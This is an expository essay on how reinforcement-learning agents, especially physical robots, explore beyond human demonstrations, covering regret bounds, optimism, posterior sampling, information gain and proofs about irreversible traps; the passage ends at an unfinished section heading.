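# Exploration beyond human priors in the real world, and the limits that keep it safe

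## What exploration means and why the physical world changes it

Exploration means taking actions to learn about the environment rather than for their expected reward. A Go program and a walking robot that learn by trial and error both have to try actions whose results they cannot predict. The program can lose a million games against itself, using only electricity, but a robot that falls once may crack a joint and learn nothing more until someone repairs it. Most of the famous successes of trial-and-error learning came from board games, video games and other simulated settings, so the usual methods rely on assumptions that do not hold for a robot.

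### Agents, rewards and the reason to explore

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An *agent*, the program that makes the decisions, observes the *state* of itself and its surroundings, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from practice, gives the example of an arm that keeps missing a grasp. The state is the position of the arm and the object, the action is the next motor command, and the reward might be 1 for a stable grasp and 0 for anything else. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. In current robots it is usually a neural network.

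The standard mathematical form of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has five parts, ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩, in the notation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. P gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action ("Markov" means that nothing earlier matters). R gives the reward. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is to find the policy π with the highest expected return:

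J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything that chance decides.

An agent that knew P and R could work out the best policy without trying any actions. A real agent usually starts without them, and it can learn what an action does only by taking it or from a record of someone else taking it. It therefore faces a trade-off between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best so far, and exploring, which means trying another that may be better or worse. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a coin used to test a new machine can't be played on the best one found so far. Delayed rewards make the problem harder. The textbook chapter *Exploration and Exploitation* explains that early estimates of an action's value may then come from an unrepresentative sample.

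Exploration can be very crude. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays old video games by watching a screen through a camera and pushing a real joystick. The agent controlling it usually takes the action it rates highest, but one time in 64 it picks an action at random, regardless of what it has yet to learn. At fifteen decisions a second, that makes a random action about every four seconds.

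### Two kinds of distance from human behaviour

A human prior is anything an agent takes from people before it acts, such as demonstrations, pretraining data or hand-designed rules. It makes some behaviours likely and others nearly impossible. "Far from human priors" can mean two things.

The first is low probability. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Fan Hui, a professional player quoted by Google Arts & Culture, says AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose its famous Move 37 in the second game. People can also find moves this rare. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same odds for Lee's Move 78, which helped him win the fourth game.

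How much a low probability matters depends on how long each try takes. If a policy produces the right action with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in ten thousand, it takes about 6,900 tries to have a 50% chance of seeing the action. A computer can run those quickly, but a robot that makes one attempt a minute needs almost five days. If the solution requires three such actions in a row, its probability drops to one in a trillion, and neither the computer nor the robot can realistically find it by sampling. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about language models, which give every possible answer some positive probability but make many correct ones too unlikely to appear in any realistic number of samples. It also reports that, after reinforcement learning, a small model solved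 48 questions that it had never solved before training within the sampling budget, but failed to solve 175 that it had solved before.

Random noise does little to help a policy find new kinds of behavior, because it only varies what the policy already does. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) gives the example of a child who has only seen towers built one block at a time. Past a certain height, adding a single block to one side tips the tower over. Placing two blocks at once, one on each side, keeps it balanced, but small variations on placing one block at a time never lead to this method.

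The second meaning concerns states that the human data never cover. A policy that copies demonstrations has examples only for the situations its demonstrators met. If the gripper drifts slightly off the object into a situation that no demonstration contains, as Luo and colleagues describe, the policy may have no good action to take. It will still act, but without data to support the action. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that collecting more demonstrations does not directly fix this, because people mostly demonstrate competent behaviour and seldom reach awkward states. Even when the data include two states, they may not show how to move between them. In the paper's simulated packing task, standard demonstrations showed a cracker box in four places (the table and three trays) but only three distinct moves between them. When a second person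 kept disturbing the scene during recording, the data contained seven distinct moves.

Unusual actions and unfamiliar states don't always occur together. Move 37 was a strange action in a game that people know well. Pushing a box aside to make room for another is an ordinary action, but a robot may not have learned it because no demonstrator ever got stuck there. Covering more states also doesn't guarantee that a robot will find unusual actions. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) started robots from one demonstration and gradually widened the range of starting positions. The robots learned to handle more arrangements, but still had difficulty with those that needed a new way of manipulating the object.

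### Better is not the same as new

An agent can outperform people without being far from them in either sense. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to imitate chess games, and the model could sometimes play better than every player in its data. It did this by picking the most probable move nearly every time, which works because players make different mistakes that largely cancel out. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect with a hundred simulated experts who each knew a fifth of the facts. The model that imitated them answered over 80 percent of the questions correctly. Imitators can also gain by following whichever source knows the subject, or by combining facts that no single source held together. Combining facts comes closest to novelty, but the facts all come from the experts.

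Similarly, a robot can score higher just by working faster. The reward that Kowshik and colleagues use subtracts a point for every step until the task is done, so a robot that makes the demonstrator's movements in half the time scores higher without discovering anything new. Success rates and scores alone therefore cannot show that an agent has gone beyond the human prior, and someone has to compare its behaviour with the demonstration data.

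### The case for going beyond imitation

In the best-known argument for exploring further, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But they argue that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects, because new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs are not in the human record. They also argue that when the reward comes from a person judging an action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the person undervalues. They propose that agents learn from the measured effects of their own actions, and explore the real world with methods that find behaviours "radically different from human priors". They predict that such methods will come but do not describe one.

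At one point they make the stronger claim that agents trained on human judgements "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The chess result narrows this claim without refuting it. An agent that imitates people can beat each of them, but it has no source of knowledge beyond theirs.

Their successful examples come from settings where a failed attempt uses up only computation. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by testing its attempts with a formal proof checker. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 came from the same kind of setting. Silver's new laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to drop pretraining and imitation. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes an agent learning "in a world built to teach it", which sounds more like a simulator than the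 physical world.

### What a simulator has and a robot lacks

A simulator can be reset, copied to run in parallel and run faster than real time, and it allows failure without damage and gives a complete view of the state. A robot in a room has none of these advantages by default.

A reset returns the agent and its surroundings to a starting state after an attempt. In software this takes one instruction, and the programmer can choose any starting state. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this freedom to start the simulated robot in many different kinds of contact with the object, so the agent does not have to find those situations itself. In a laboratory, a person has to put the objects back, which is costly, or the robot has to learn to do it. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), if nobody notices a failed reset, the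 next attempt starts from the wrong state and enters the data under the wrong label. Learning without resets is harder still. In one test in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), agents without resets reached high reward only when they received a compact description of the state instead of camera images.

Exact copies of a simulated agent can gather many lifetimes of experience at once, but physical copies are never exact. When Javed and colleagues moved trained policies from one joystick robot to another of identical build, performance fell in all six games they tried. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

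Training is slower on the same robot than in simulation. The robot's main experiments took about 145 hours. Simulated training can use hundreds of millions of frames, and at thirty frames a second the robot would need 39 days to collect one hundred million. A simulated game also normally pauses while the agent computes its next move, but the physical game continues. The robot takes about a sixth of a second to respond, not counting any time spent choosing an action.

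Hardware also breaks. During testing on Pong and similar games, screws came loose, plastic gears wore out and a plastic connecting part snapped. After the team fixed these, the joystick wore out because the robot moved it too jerkily. The damage can be far worse in other settings. Harris (2025), in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, reports the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad's example of an agent steering the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider, where one error could send protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe.

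Finally, a simulator can give the agent the exact position of every object and the exact reward. A robot has to rely on noisy cameras and other sensors, and it must infer even whether it has returned to its starting state, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) notes. The reward also has to be measured, and if an automatic check wrongly counts a slipping grasp as a success, the agent learns to let objects slip.

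Many robots learn in simulation before they act in the world, but this approach has two problems. First, simulators are wrong in places, and a policy can score well by exploiting the errors, according to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). An agent that searches hard for unusual behaviour seems especially likely to find them. Second, a simulator is itself a human prior, because it contains what its designers knew about friction, contact and materials. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes performance as limited by the quality of such priors when there is no further learning on the real robot. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also observes that good simulators are rare, so for many systems all exploration has to happen on the system itself.

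### Counting the cost

*Regret* is how much less reward an agent earns while learning than a reference policy would have earned. The reference is usually the best policy or that of a mentor, meaning a person or system the agent can ask for help. Over T steps, regret is the sum of r*ₜ − rₜ, where r*ₜ is the reference policy's reward at step t and rₜ is the agent's. If a robot drops 30 cups while learning and the best policy would have dropped 2, its regret is 28 cups. Because regret is a total, an agent can take any single loss and still have low regret, provided later gains outweigh it.

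An agent can learn from a risky action only if some of its uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and more experience removes it. Uncertainty from noise remains however much the agent learns. A few careful steps reveal whether a new floor is slippery, but a thousand throws of a fair die do not help predict the next one. The two kinds of uncertainty can look alike in an agent's behavior. Yardımcı samples several action sequences for the same observation and measures how widely they spread. A wide spread can mean that several solutions exist, if the state is familiar and the policy handles it well, or that the policy has not learned what to do, if the state is new. An agent that rewards itself for surprise, as curiosity methods do, has to tell these cases apart.

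*Irreversibility* means that no later action restores what an earlier one changed. An engineer can roll back a robot's software after a bad update, but a vase it has broken stays broken. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can never recover the lost reward or options, and traps are a problem for the mathematics as well as the hardware. Harris reports that Silver advises using reinforcement learning where mistakes are small and the agent can learn from them to avoid big ones. That works if small mistakes give warning of the big ones, but with a beam pipe there may be no such warning.

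A *safety constraint* is a limit, separate from the reward, on the harm or cost a policy may incur. The agent maximises its expected total reward J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, where C(π) is the expected cost and d is the limit. The common alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (2021) notes that this is not always desirable. If a delivery robot is only penalised for collisions, the reward from fast deliveries can outweigh the penalty for hitting someone, whereas extra deliveries cannot make up for exceeding a limit on collisions.

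Some constraints rule out much more new behaviour than others. The joystick robot has a reflex that halts a motor and briefly cuts its torque whenever the current passes 1,200 milliamps. This protects the gears but still lets the agent combine its eighteen actions, which the designers fixed by hand, in any order, including orders no human player has tried. A rule that kept the agent close to recorded human play might also have protected the gears, but it would have ruled out most of those untried sequences.

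## Proofs of efficient exploration by optimism, posterior sampling and information gain

An agent free to try new sequences of actions still needs a way to choose among them, because there are usually far too many to try at random. Mathematicians have proved, for simplified settings, how fast an agent can learn if it explores what it does not yet know. The main methods are optimism, posterior sampling and information gain, and versions of them now run on simulated robots and at least one real robot.

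### Why random actions fail

In one example, an agent moves along a chain of 50 positions with two possible actions at each. One action moves it forward and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. If the agent chooses at random, it gets all 50 choices right about once in 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) attempts. A robot making one attempt a minute would need about two billion years.

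The usual kinds of noise don't help. The joystick robot, which acts at random one time in 64, uses *ε-greedy* exploration, where ε is the share of random actions. *Boltzmann* exploration makes an action more likely the higher its estimated value. But until the agent has reached the end of the chain once, both actions have an estimated value of zero everywhere, so either method chooses between them with equal probability. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, criticize both methods more generally because neither takes account of what the agent doesn't know.

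Suppose instead that the agent records which actions it has tried in each position and always prefers one it hasn't. If an action has the same result every time, the agent makes each wrong move at most once, so it fails at most 50 times and reaches the end by the 51st attempt. The methods below extend this idea to noisy worlds, where one try is not enough to judge an action.

### Optimism

An optimistic agent acts as if the best plausible version of the world were true. It collects a high reward if that version is true, and otherwise gets evidence against that version and eventually stops acting on it.

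For slot machines with unknown payouts, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this into a short formula called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". Each machine, or arm, gets the score

x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

Here x̄ is the arm's average reward so far, n is the number of times the agent has played it, and t is the total number of plays across all arms. The agent plays the arm with the highest score. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty about the arm, which shrinks as the agent plays that arm and grows slowly while it plays others.

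Say the agent has played a familiar arm 1,000 times, with an average of 0.6, and a new arm 4 times, with an average of 0.4. Then t is 1,004 and 2 ln t is about 13.8. The familiar arm's bonus is √(13.8/1,000), or 0.12, for a score of 0.72. The new arm's bonus is √(13.8/4), or 1.86, for a score of 2.26. So the agent plays the new arm, even though its average is lower. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a score of 2.26 is higher than any possible average, which means the agent can rule out almost nothing after four plays. If the new arm keeps averaging 0.4, the agent plays it 135 more times before going back to the familiar one, and gives up about 27 points of reward to check that the new arm isn't better.

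Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of UCB1 after t plays is at most 8 ln t / Δ for each inferior arm, plus a small constant, where Δ is the gap between that arm's true average and the best one. With a gap of 0.2, the bound is about 550 points after a million plays, while an agent that kept choosing at random one time in ten would lose about 10,000. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no method can avoid logarithmic growth. The UCB1 proof assumes that rewards stay within a known range and that each arm's true average never changes.

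Random exploration can do well on slot machines. When the team reduced the rate of random plays in proportion to 1/t, regret again grew only logarithmically. With good tuning, this version performed best in almost all of their tests, but with bad tuning it quickly got worse. Random actions will eventually try every arm of a slot machine because each arm is one action away, but they are much less likely to reach the reward in the chain, which is 50 correct actions away.

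Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extended optimism to problems with many states. Their algorithm, UCRL2, estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from counts of what has followed each action in each state. It puts a margin of error around every estimate, which leaves a set of Markov decision processes consistent with the data. From this set it picks the process that offers the highest average reward, along with the best policy for it. The agent follows that policy until it has doubled its count for some action in some state, and then the algorithm recomputes the estimates, the margins and the policy.

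With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ))

S is the number of states and A the number of actions. D, the *diameter*, is the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. Because T is under a square root, running the agent a hundred times longer raises the upper limit on regret only a little more than tenfold, and the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm, some problem forces a regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT). *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) closed the gap between the upper and lower limits, apart from logarithmic factors, with a refined version of the algorithm called UCRL-V. In the very long run,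 regret grows only with ln T, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a finite limit on how large the multiplier of ln T has to be. That limit grows with the cube of the diameter.

These guarantees are weak at the scale of a real robot. On the 50-position chain, UCRL2's limit on lost reward drops below the total reward of a perfect agent only after about 10¹⁵ steps. Until then, the theorem does not rule out an agent that earns nothing, so its guarantee is hardly better than that of choosing actions at random. On longer chains the guarantee is much better than random choice, because doubling the length multiplies the waiting time for random choice by 2⁵⁰ but the time in the theorem by only about 70. The limit also describes the worst case, and actual performance can be far better.

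The proof requires finitely many states and actions, rewards in a known range, and a world that stays the same. A version of the algorithm that restarts from time to time can handle a few changes, however. The proof also requires a finite diameter, which means the agent can recover from any mistake. When the diameter may be infinite and the agent has no prior knowledge, no efficient algorithm can keep regret logarithmic, according to *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018).

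### Posterior sampling

In posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, the agent plans for a randomly drawn world instead of the best plausible one. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each way the world might work, and updates it with data after each episode to get a *posterior*. At the start of each episode, it draws one world from the posterior, works out the best policy for that world and follows it until the episode ends.

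In the slot-machine example, suppose the agent's belief about each arm is a bell curve centred on the arm's average, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 0.016 for the familiar arm and 0.25 for the new one. The agent draws a value from each curve and plays the arm with the higher draw, so it plays the new arm about one time in five, whereas UCB1 would play it every time. On the chain, the agent keeps the same sampled world for a whole attempt, so its 50 choices follow a single plan instead of being 50 separate coin tosses.

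For a finite problem with episodes of L steps, the standard limit on expected regret is of the order of L·S·√(AT), again ignoring logarithmic factors. This resembles the UCRL2 limit, with the episode length in place of the diameter. However, it applies to regret averaged over worlds drawn from the agent's own prior, so it guarantees little about the true world if the designers gave that world a very low prior probability. The limit also requires a fresh start for every episode, which for a robot means a reset.

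The guarantee for posterior sampling is weaker in more general settings. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, consider every environment that a computer program could generate, including ones where no state ever repeats. In these environments, a posterior-sampling agent's average performance over its lifetime approaches the optimum, but its performance at any given moment need not converge to it. In practice, drawing a complete model of the dynamics from the posterior is also often intractable, as Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note in *SOMBRL*.

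### Information gain

Information gain is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about its environment from an action. Cohen and colleagues measure it by how far the agent's beliefs move:

IG = Σ w(ν | after) · ln [ w(ν | after) / w(ν | before) ]

The sum runs over all possible worlds ν, and w is the probability the agent gives to each. If two worlds are equally likely and an observation rules one out, the gain is ln 2, or one bit. If the observation is equally likely in both worlds, the gain is zero. This is why an agent of this kind doesn't seek out noise for long.

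With the same bell-curve beliefs as before, another play of the new arm yields an information gain of about 0.11, compared with about 0.0005 for the familiar arm. An agent that only sought information would choose the new arm however low its rewards were. It would never settle on the best arm, so designers have to combine information gain with reward.

Cohen and colleagues do this with an agent called Inq. It considers "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to start those from which it expects to learn more. The rest of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so its exploration fades out. They proved that Inq's performance then approaches the optimum with probability 1 in any computable environment, as long as the agent gave the true environment some probability at the start and does not plan ever further ahead. The optimum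 here is the best that the agent can still achieve from wherever it has ended up. They did not prove a regret bound, so the result does not limit how much reward Inq may lose along the way.

MaxInfoRL includes a regret bound for slot machines whose payouts vary smoothly from one arm to the next. The agent plays the arm it is most uncertain about with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise plays the arm with the best estimate. With the best schedule for lowering that probability, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), which is faster than √T but slow enough that the average loss approaches zero. The paper also notes that a common shortcut, exploring for a fixed period and then only exploiting, has no such guarantee even for slot machines.

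### From counts to disagreement

Efficient exploration is harder for a robot because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. It never returns to exactly the same state, so counting visits doesn't help. It needs an estimate of uncertainty that carries over from states it has seen to similar ones.

A common solution is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks trained on the same experience to predict what an action will do. For a push that the robot has made many times, five networks might predict that a cup will slide 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 centimetres. For a push on an unfamiliar wet surface, they might predict 4, 9, 15, 22 and 30. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.6 centimetres in the first case and 9 in the second. This disagreement, σ(s,a), is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. If the cup slides unpredictably because of noise, the networks should converge on the same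 average as data come in, so the disagreement should fade, while a bonus for prediction error would remain.

MaxInfoRL adds this disagreement to an ordinary learning algorithm. Iten, Proshkin and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction*, write its objective at each step as

r(s,a) + α · H(π) + λ · ‖σ(s,a)‖

The first term is the task's reward. H(π) is the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how varied its choices are, so this term keeps the behaviour somewhat random. The last term measures how much the networks disagree across all the quantities they predict. The weights α and λ set how much the agent explores. For the last term, the original paper instead sums ln(1 + σ²/noise²) over those quantities, because this sum is an upper limit on the information gain. The paper also adjusts the term's weight automatically, by requiring the policy to seek at least as much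 information as a slowly updated copy of itself.

The team tested MaxInfoRL on simulated tasks such as swinging up a pendulum and making a humanoid walk. The most informative tests penalized the agent for large movements. Standing still then looks like a good policy to an agent that has never seen the reward for finishing the task, and earlier work had found that noise-based methods settle on it. MaxInfoRL did best in these tests, while soft actor-critic, the standard method it builds on, struggled. MaxInfoRL was slightly slow to learn to stand upright, a task with little to explore. The proof for the full algorithm shows that its updates converge but does not bound its regret.

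SOMBRL, from an overlapping team, supplies such a bound for agents that plan inside a learned model. The model's error in predicting a policy's total reward is at most a multiple of the uncertainty the policy meets along the way, so adding that multiple to the prediction gives an upper bound on the true reward, with high probability. An agent that maximises reward plus λ‖σ‖ is therefore optimistic without UCRL2's search through every plausible model. Its regret after N episodes is at most of the order of Γ^(3/2)·√N, where Γ is the most information that N episodes could provide.

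The proof assumes bounded rewards, well-behaved noise and dynamics smooth enough for a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives an error margin with each prediction. It also assumes those margins are reliable, which neural networks don't guarantee, and the networks in an ensemble can all agree on a wrong answer. The size of Γ also matters. For a common type of smooth function, its upper bound grows as ln N raised to the number of state and action dimensions plus one. That power is 89 for the simulated humanoid in the experiments, so the formula is useless for any number of attempts that someone could actually run. In practice, the team tunes λ.

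The strongest evidence that the method works outside these assumptions is a test on a radio-controlled car. The car had to drift into a parking position and was rewarded only when it came close to succeeding. With the uncertainty bonus, it learned the manoeuvre in 20 trials. Without the bonus, the same learning method succeeded in one run out of five, and in the others the car ended up staying where it started. Nobody had to demonstrate the drift, but the car's model started with some rough physics, which is a human prior about how cars move, though not about how people drive them.

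### Learning the dynamics before any task

A robot may need a model that works for tasks nobody has chosen yet. OPAX, the algorithm in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* by Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), uses no task reward and plans each episode to collect as much information about the dynamics as possible. Its model can't predict exactly where an action will lead, so it plans as if each action will lead to whichever next state, within the model's margin of error, makes the episode most informative.

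For smooth dynamics with Gaussian noise, the team proved that the largest uncertainty left on any path shrinks at least as fast as β·L^(3/2)·√(γ/N), where N is the number of episodes, L is the length of each episode, β is the width of the error margins and γ measures how complicated the dynamics are. For many kinds of smooth function, this bound goes to zero as N grows, so the agent eventually learns what happens in every state it can reach within an episode. If the noise is not Gaussian, the bound grows exponentially with L.

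In simulation, OPAX and simpler uncertainty-seeking methods learned much better models than an agent that acted at random, whose model was not good enough to get a small car up a hill. OPAX also matched an optimistic agent on the tasks that agent was trained for, and did considerably better on new ones, because the other agent had explored only what its own tasks required. The planner's extra optimism mattered less. On a simulated arm with four blocks, OPAX did about as well as the best existing method.

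### When the robot wears out

Most of these proofs assume that the dynamics stay fixed, but the joystick robot's gears wore down during testing. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why changing dynamics undermine an uncertainty bonus. A Gaussian process's uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate, even if the robot has changed since the data were collected. The model can then be wrong while its estimated uncertainty is tiny, so the bonus gives the agent no incentive to explore again.

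The solution is to discard old data. One version of the algorithm empties its memory at regular intervals, and another keeps only the most recent episodes. In a test on a simulated pendulum whose motor suddenly weakened, both versions recovered, while SOMBRL, which kept all its data, did not. The proof bounds regret against the best policy for each episode, and the bound depends on how much the dynamics change in total. Discarding data has a drawback for safety, because once the agent loses its record of a harmful action, the outcome of that action becomes uncertain again and the agent receives a new bonus for trying it.

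Under further assumptions, SOMBRL also has a regret bound for a single run without resets, which is closer to how a robot would have to learn outside a laboratory. In this setting, the agent updates its policy only after it has encountered enough uncertainty to make the update worthwhile.

### Indifferent to habit and to danger

None of these bonuses depends on what people do. If the agent is equally uncertain about two actions, both get the same bonus, even if people perform one every day and have never thought of the other. The methods are therefore well suited to finding behaviour outside the human prior. Adding human demonstrations to the training data can even push the agent further from human habits, because the model becomes more certain about the states that people visit and the bonus there falls.

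The neutrality is limited because people still choose the sensors, the available actions and the kind of function the model can learn. They may also decide which kinds of uncertainty matter most. Iten, Proshkin and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement alone can encourage erratic movements in empty air, so they gave extra weight to uncertainty about touch, which is a human prior about what a robot should explore.

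These methods also don't account for danger. Suppose a robot has never pushed a cup across a table or off its edge. If the ensemble's predictions differ equally for the two pushes, both earn the same bonus. The push off the edge may earn more, because a falling cup can break or roll in many ways. Optimism makes this worse, because the agent acts as if the push will turn out as well as the data allow. The OPAX theorem covers every state the robot can reach, so if it can reach the top of a staircase, it has to learn what happens there too.

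Suppose that each play of the new arm in the slot machine example also has a 1% chance of destroying the machine. After the four plays so far, there is a 96% chance that the machine is intact and the agent has seen no sign of the danger. UCB1 would then play the arm up to 135 more times, with a 74% chance of destroying the machine. The theorem still holds, but it assumes that the agent can always play again and that no single play can lose more than one point.

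Designers can add a penalty to the reward only for dangers they know about. For unknown dangers, the agent can rely only on its uncertainty. Designers can make the agent cautious by subtracting this uncertainty from an estimate of safety instead of adding it to the reward, but the agent then avoids harmless unknowns as well.

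## Proofs about traps and what a mentor adds

Suppose a robot faces two buttons it has never pressed. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, whatever the robot does afterwards. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An uncertainty bonus doesn't help, because both buttons get the same one, and neither does more time, because the first press determines all later rewards.

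### Why regret grows in a straight line

In one possible world button A leads to Heaven, and in the other button B does. The two look identical until the agent presses something, so it presses A with the same probability p in both. A wrong press loses the agent T − 1 points over T steps, since only the first step gives the same reward either way. The expected regret is therefore (1 − p)(T − 1) in the first world and p(T − 1) in the second. These add up to T − 1, so in at least one world the expected regret is (T − 1)/2 or more. The average loss per step in that world approaches at least half a point as T grows, whereas the algorithms in the previous section drove that average towards zero.

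An agent can't solve this by refusing to choose, because if waiting earns no reward, an agent that waits forever loses about one point per step in both worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a version in which the agent starts in a state with a reward of 1 per step. One action keeps it there, and the other sends it permanently to a state with a reward of 0. In a second world the two actions are swapped. Again, every algorithm has regret that grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two worlds.

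Most proofs avoid the problem by assumption, most commonly that the agent can recover from anything. In an *ergodic* Markov decision process, every state can be reached from every other with probability 1 under a suitable policy, so the agent can leave Hell. UCRL2's finite diameter is an assumption of this kind. Other proofs assume resets, so a wrong press ruins only one episode and the agent can try the other button in the next. For a robot, assuming resets means assuming that someone can always repair whatever it breaks.

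A less obvious way for a proof to handle traps is to change the definition of regret. Some proofs compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent in Hell then has no further regret, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by such measures, in a general enough class of environments, eventually enter every trap they come across.

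### An agent that has to try everything

Asymptotic optimality doesn't count an agent's past mistakes against it. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that an agent guaranteed to meet this standard in every environment will almost certainly be destroyed or incapacitated.

The proofs cover every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. States need not repeat, the rules may change over time, and nobody resets the environment. The *value* of a policy at some moment is its expected return from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, the gap between its value and the best value still available to it shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap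 over time shrinks to zero. Both definitions come from *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011). Of the agents in the previous section, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal and the posterior-sampling agent is weakly so.

The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment never gets arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may sometimes get the maximum reward, but it can't settle permanently into near-perfect rewards. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's word, "incapacitated".

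The proof shows that the agent must try everything infinitely often. Suppose a robot keeps returning to the top of a staircase but steps off only five times in its life. A second world is identical except that the sixth step off the stairs brings the maximum reward forever. The robot never takes that step, so it sees the same things and acts the same way in both worlds. In the second world, though, each later visit to the stairs offers a value of 1, while the No Heaven assumption keeps the robot's own value below 1 by a margin that never shrinks to zero. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every computable world, so the robot must step off a sixth time. The same argument applies to a seventh step, an eighth and so on, and Cohen and colleagues extend it by induction to plans of any length.

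If each step off the stairs has a probability of at least ε of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of surviving n such steps is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. When ε is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving 10,000 steps is below one in 20,000.

The other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. A robot that can still move around a building can nearly always find a staircase to throw itself down, so to lose every such opportunity it would have to lose most of its other abilities too. Cohen and colleagues compare this with mental hospitals, where even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction. They don't call a chess program incapacitated, because it never had the means to destroy itself.

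The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents and covers only opportunities that keep arising at a steady rate. The No Heaven assumption is unnecessary for the known asymptotically optimal agents, because they try everything regardless.

### Exploring less and less

An agent could try to protect itself by exploring less often as it gets older. Suppose every exploratory step has a 10% chance of destroying it and all other steps are harmless. If it explores at step t with probability 1/t, its chance of surviving T steps is

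(1 − 0.1/1) × (1 − 0.1/2) × (1 − 0.1/3) × … × (1 − 0.1/T)

After a million steps, the agent's chance of survival is about 24%, even though the schedule calls for only about 14 exploratory steps in that time. From then on, the chance halves each time the agent's lifetime grows about a thousandfold, and it approaches zero in the limit.

If the agent explores with probability 1/t² instead, its chance of surviving forever is about 84%. However, this schedule averages only 1.6 exploratory steps over an infinite lifetime, with the first at step 1. After step 100, the agent has about a 1% chance of ever exploring again. It will probably never learn anything that takes several tries.

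The difference is that the probabilities 1/t add up to infinity, while the probabilities 1/t² have a finite sum. With a fixed hazard, an infinite sum means certain destruction and a finite sum means that the agent eventually stops exploring, so no schedule avoids both. Even 1/t may be too little exploration in a world that keeps changing. Cohen and colleagues mention features of the environment that appear at ever longer intervals. If an opportunity comes up only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent exploring at rate 1/t will, on average, explore during just one of them.

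The weak point of this illustration is its fixed hazard. A real agent that survives long enough might learn which unknowns are dangerous and explore only the others.

### Does the theorem ask too much?

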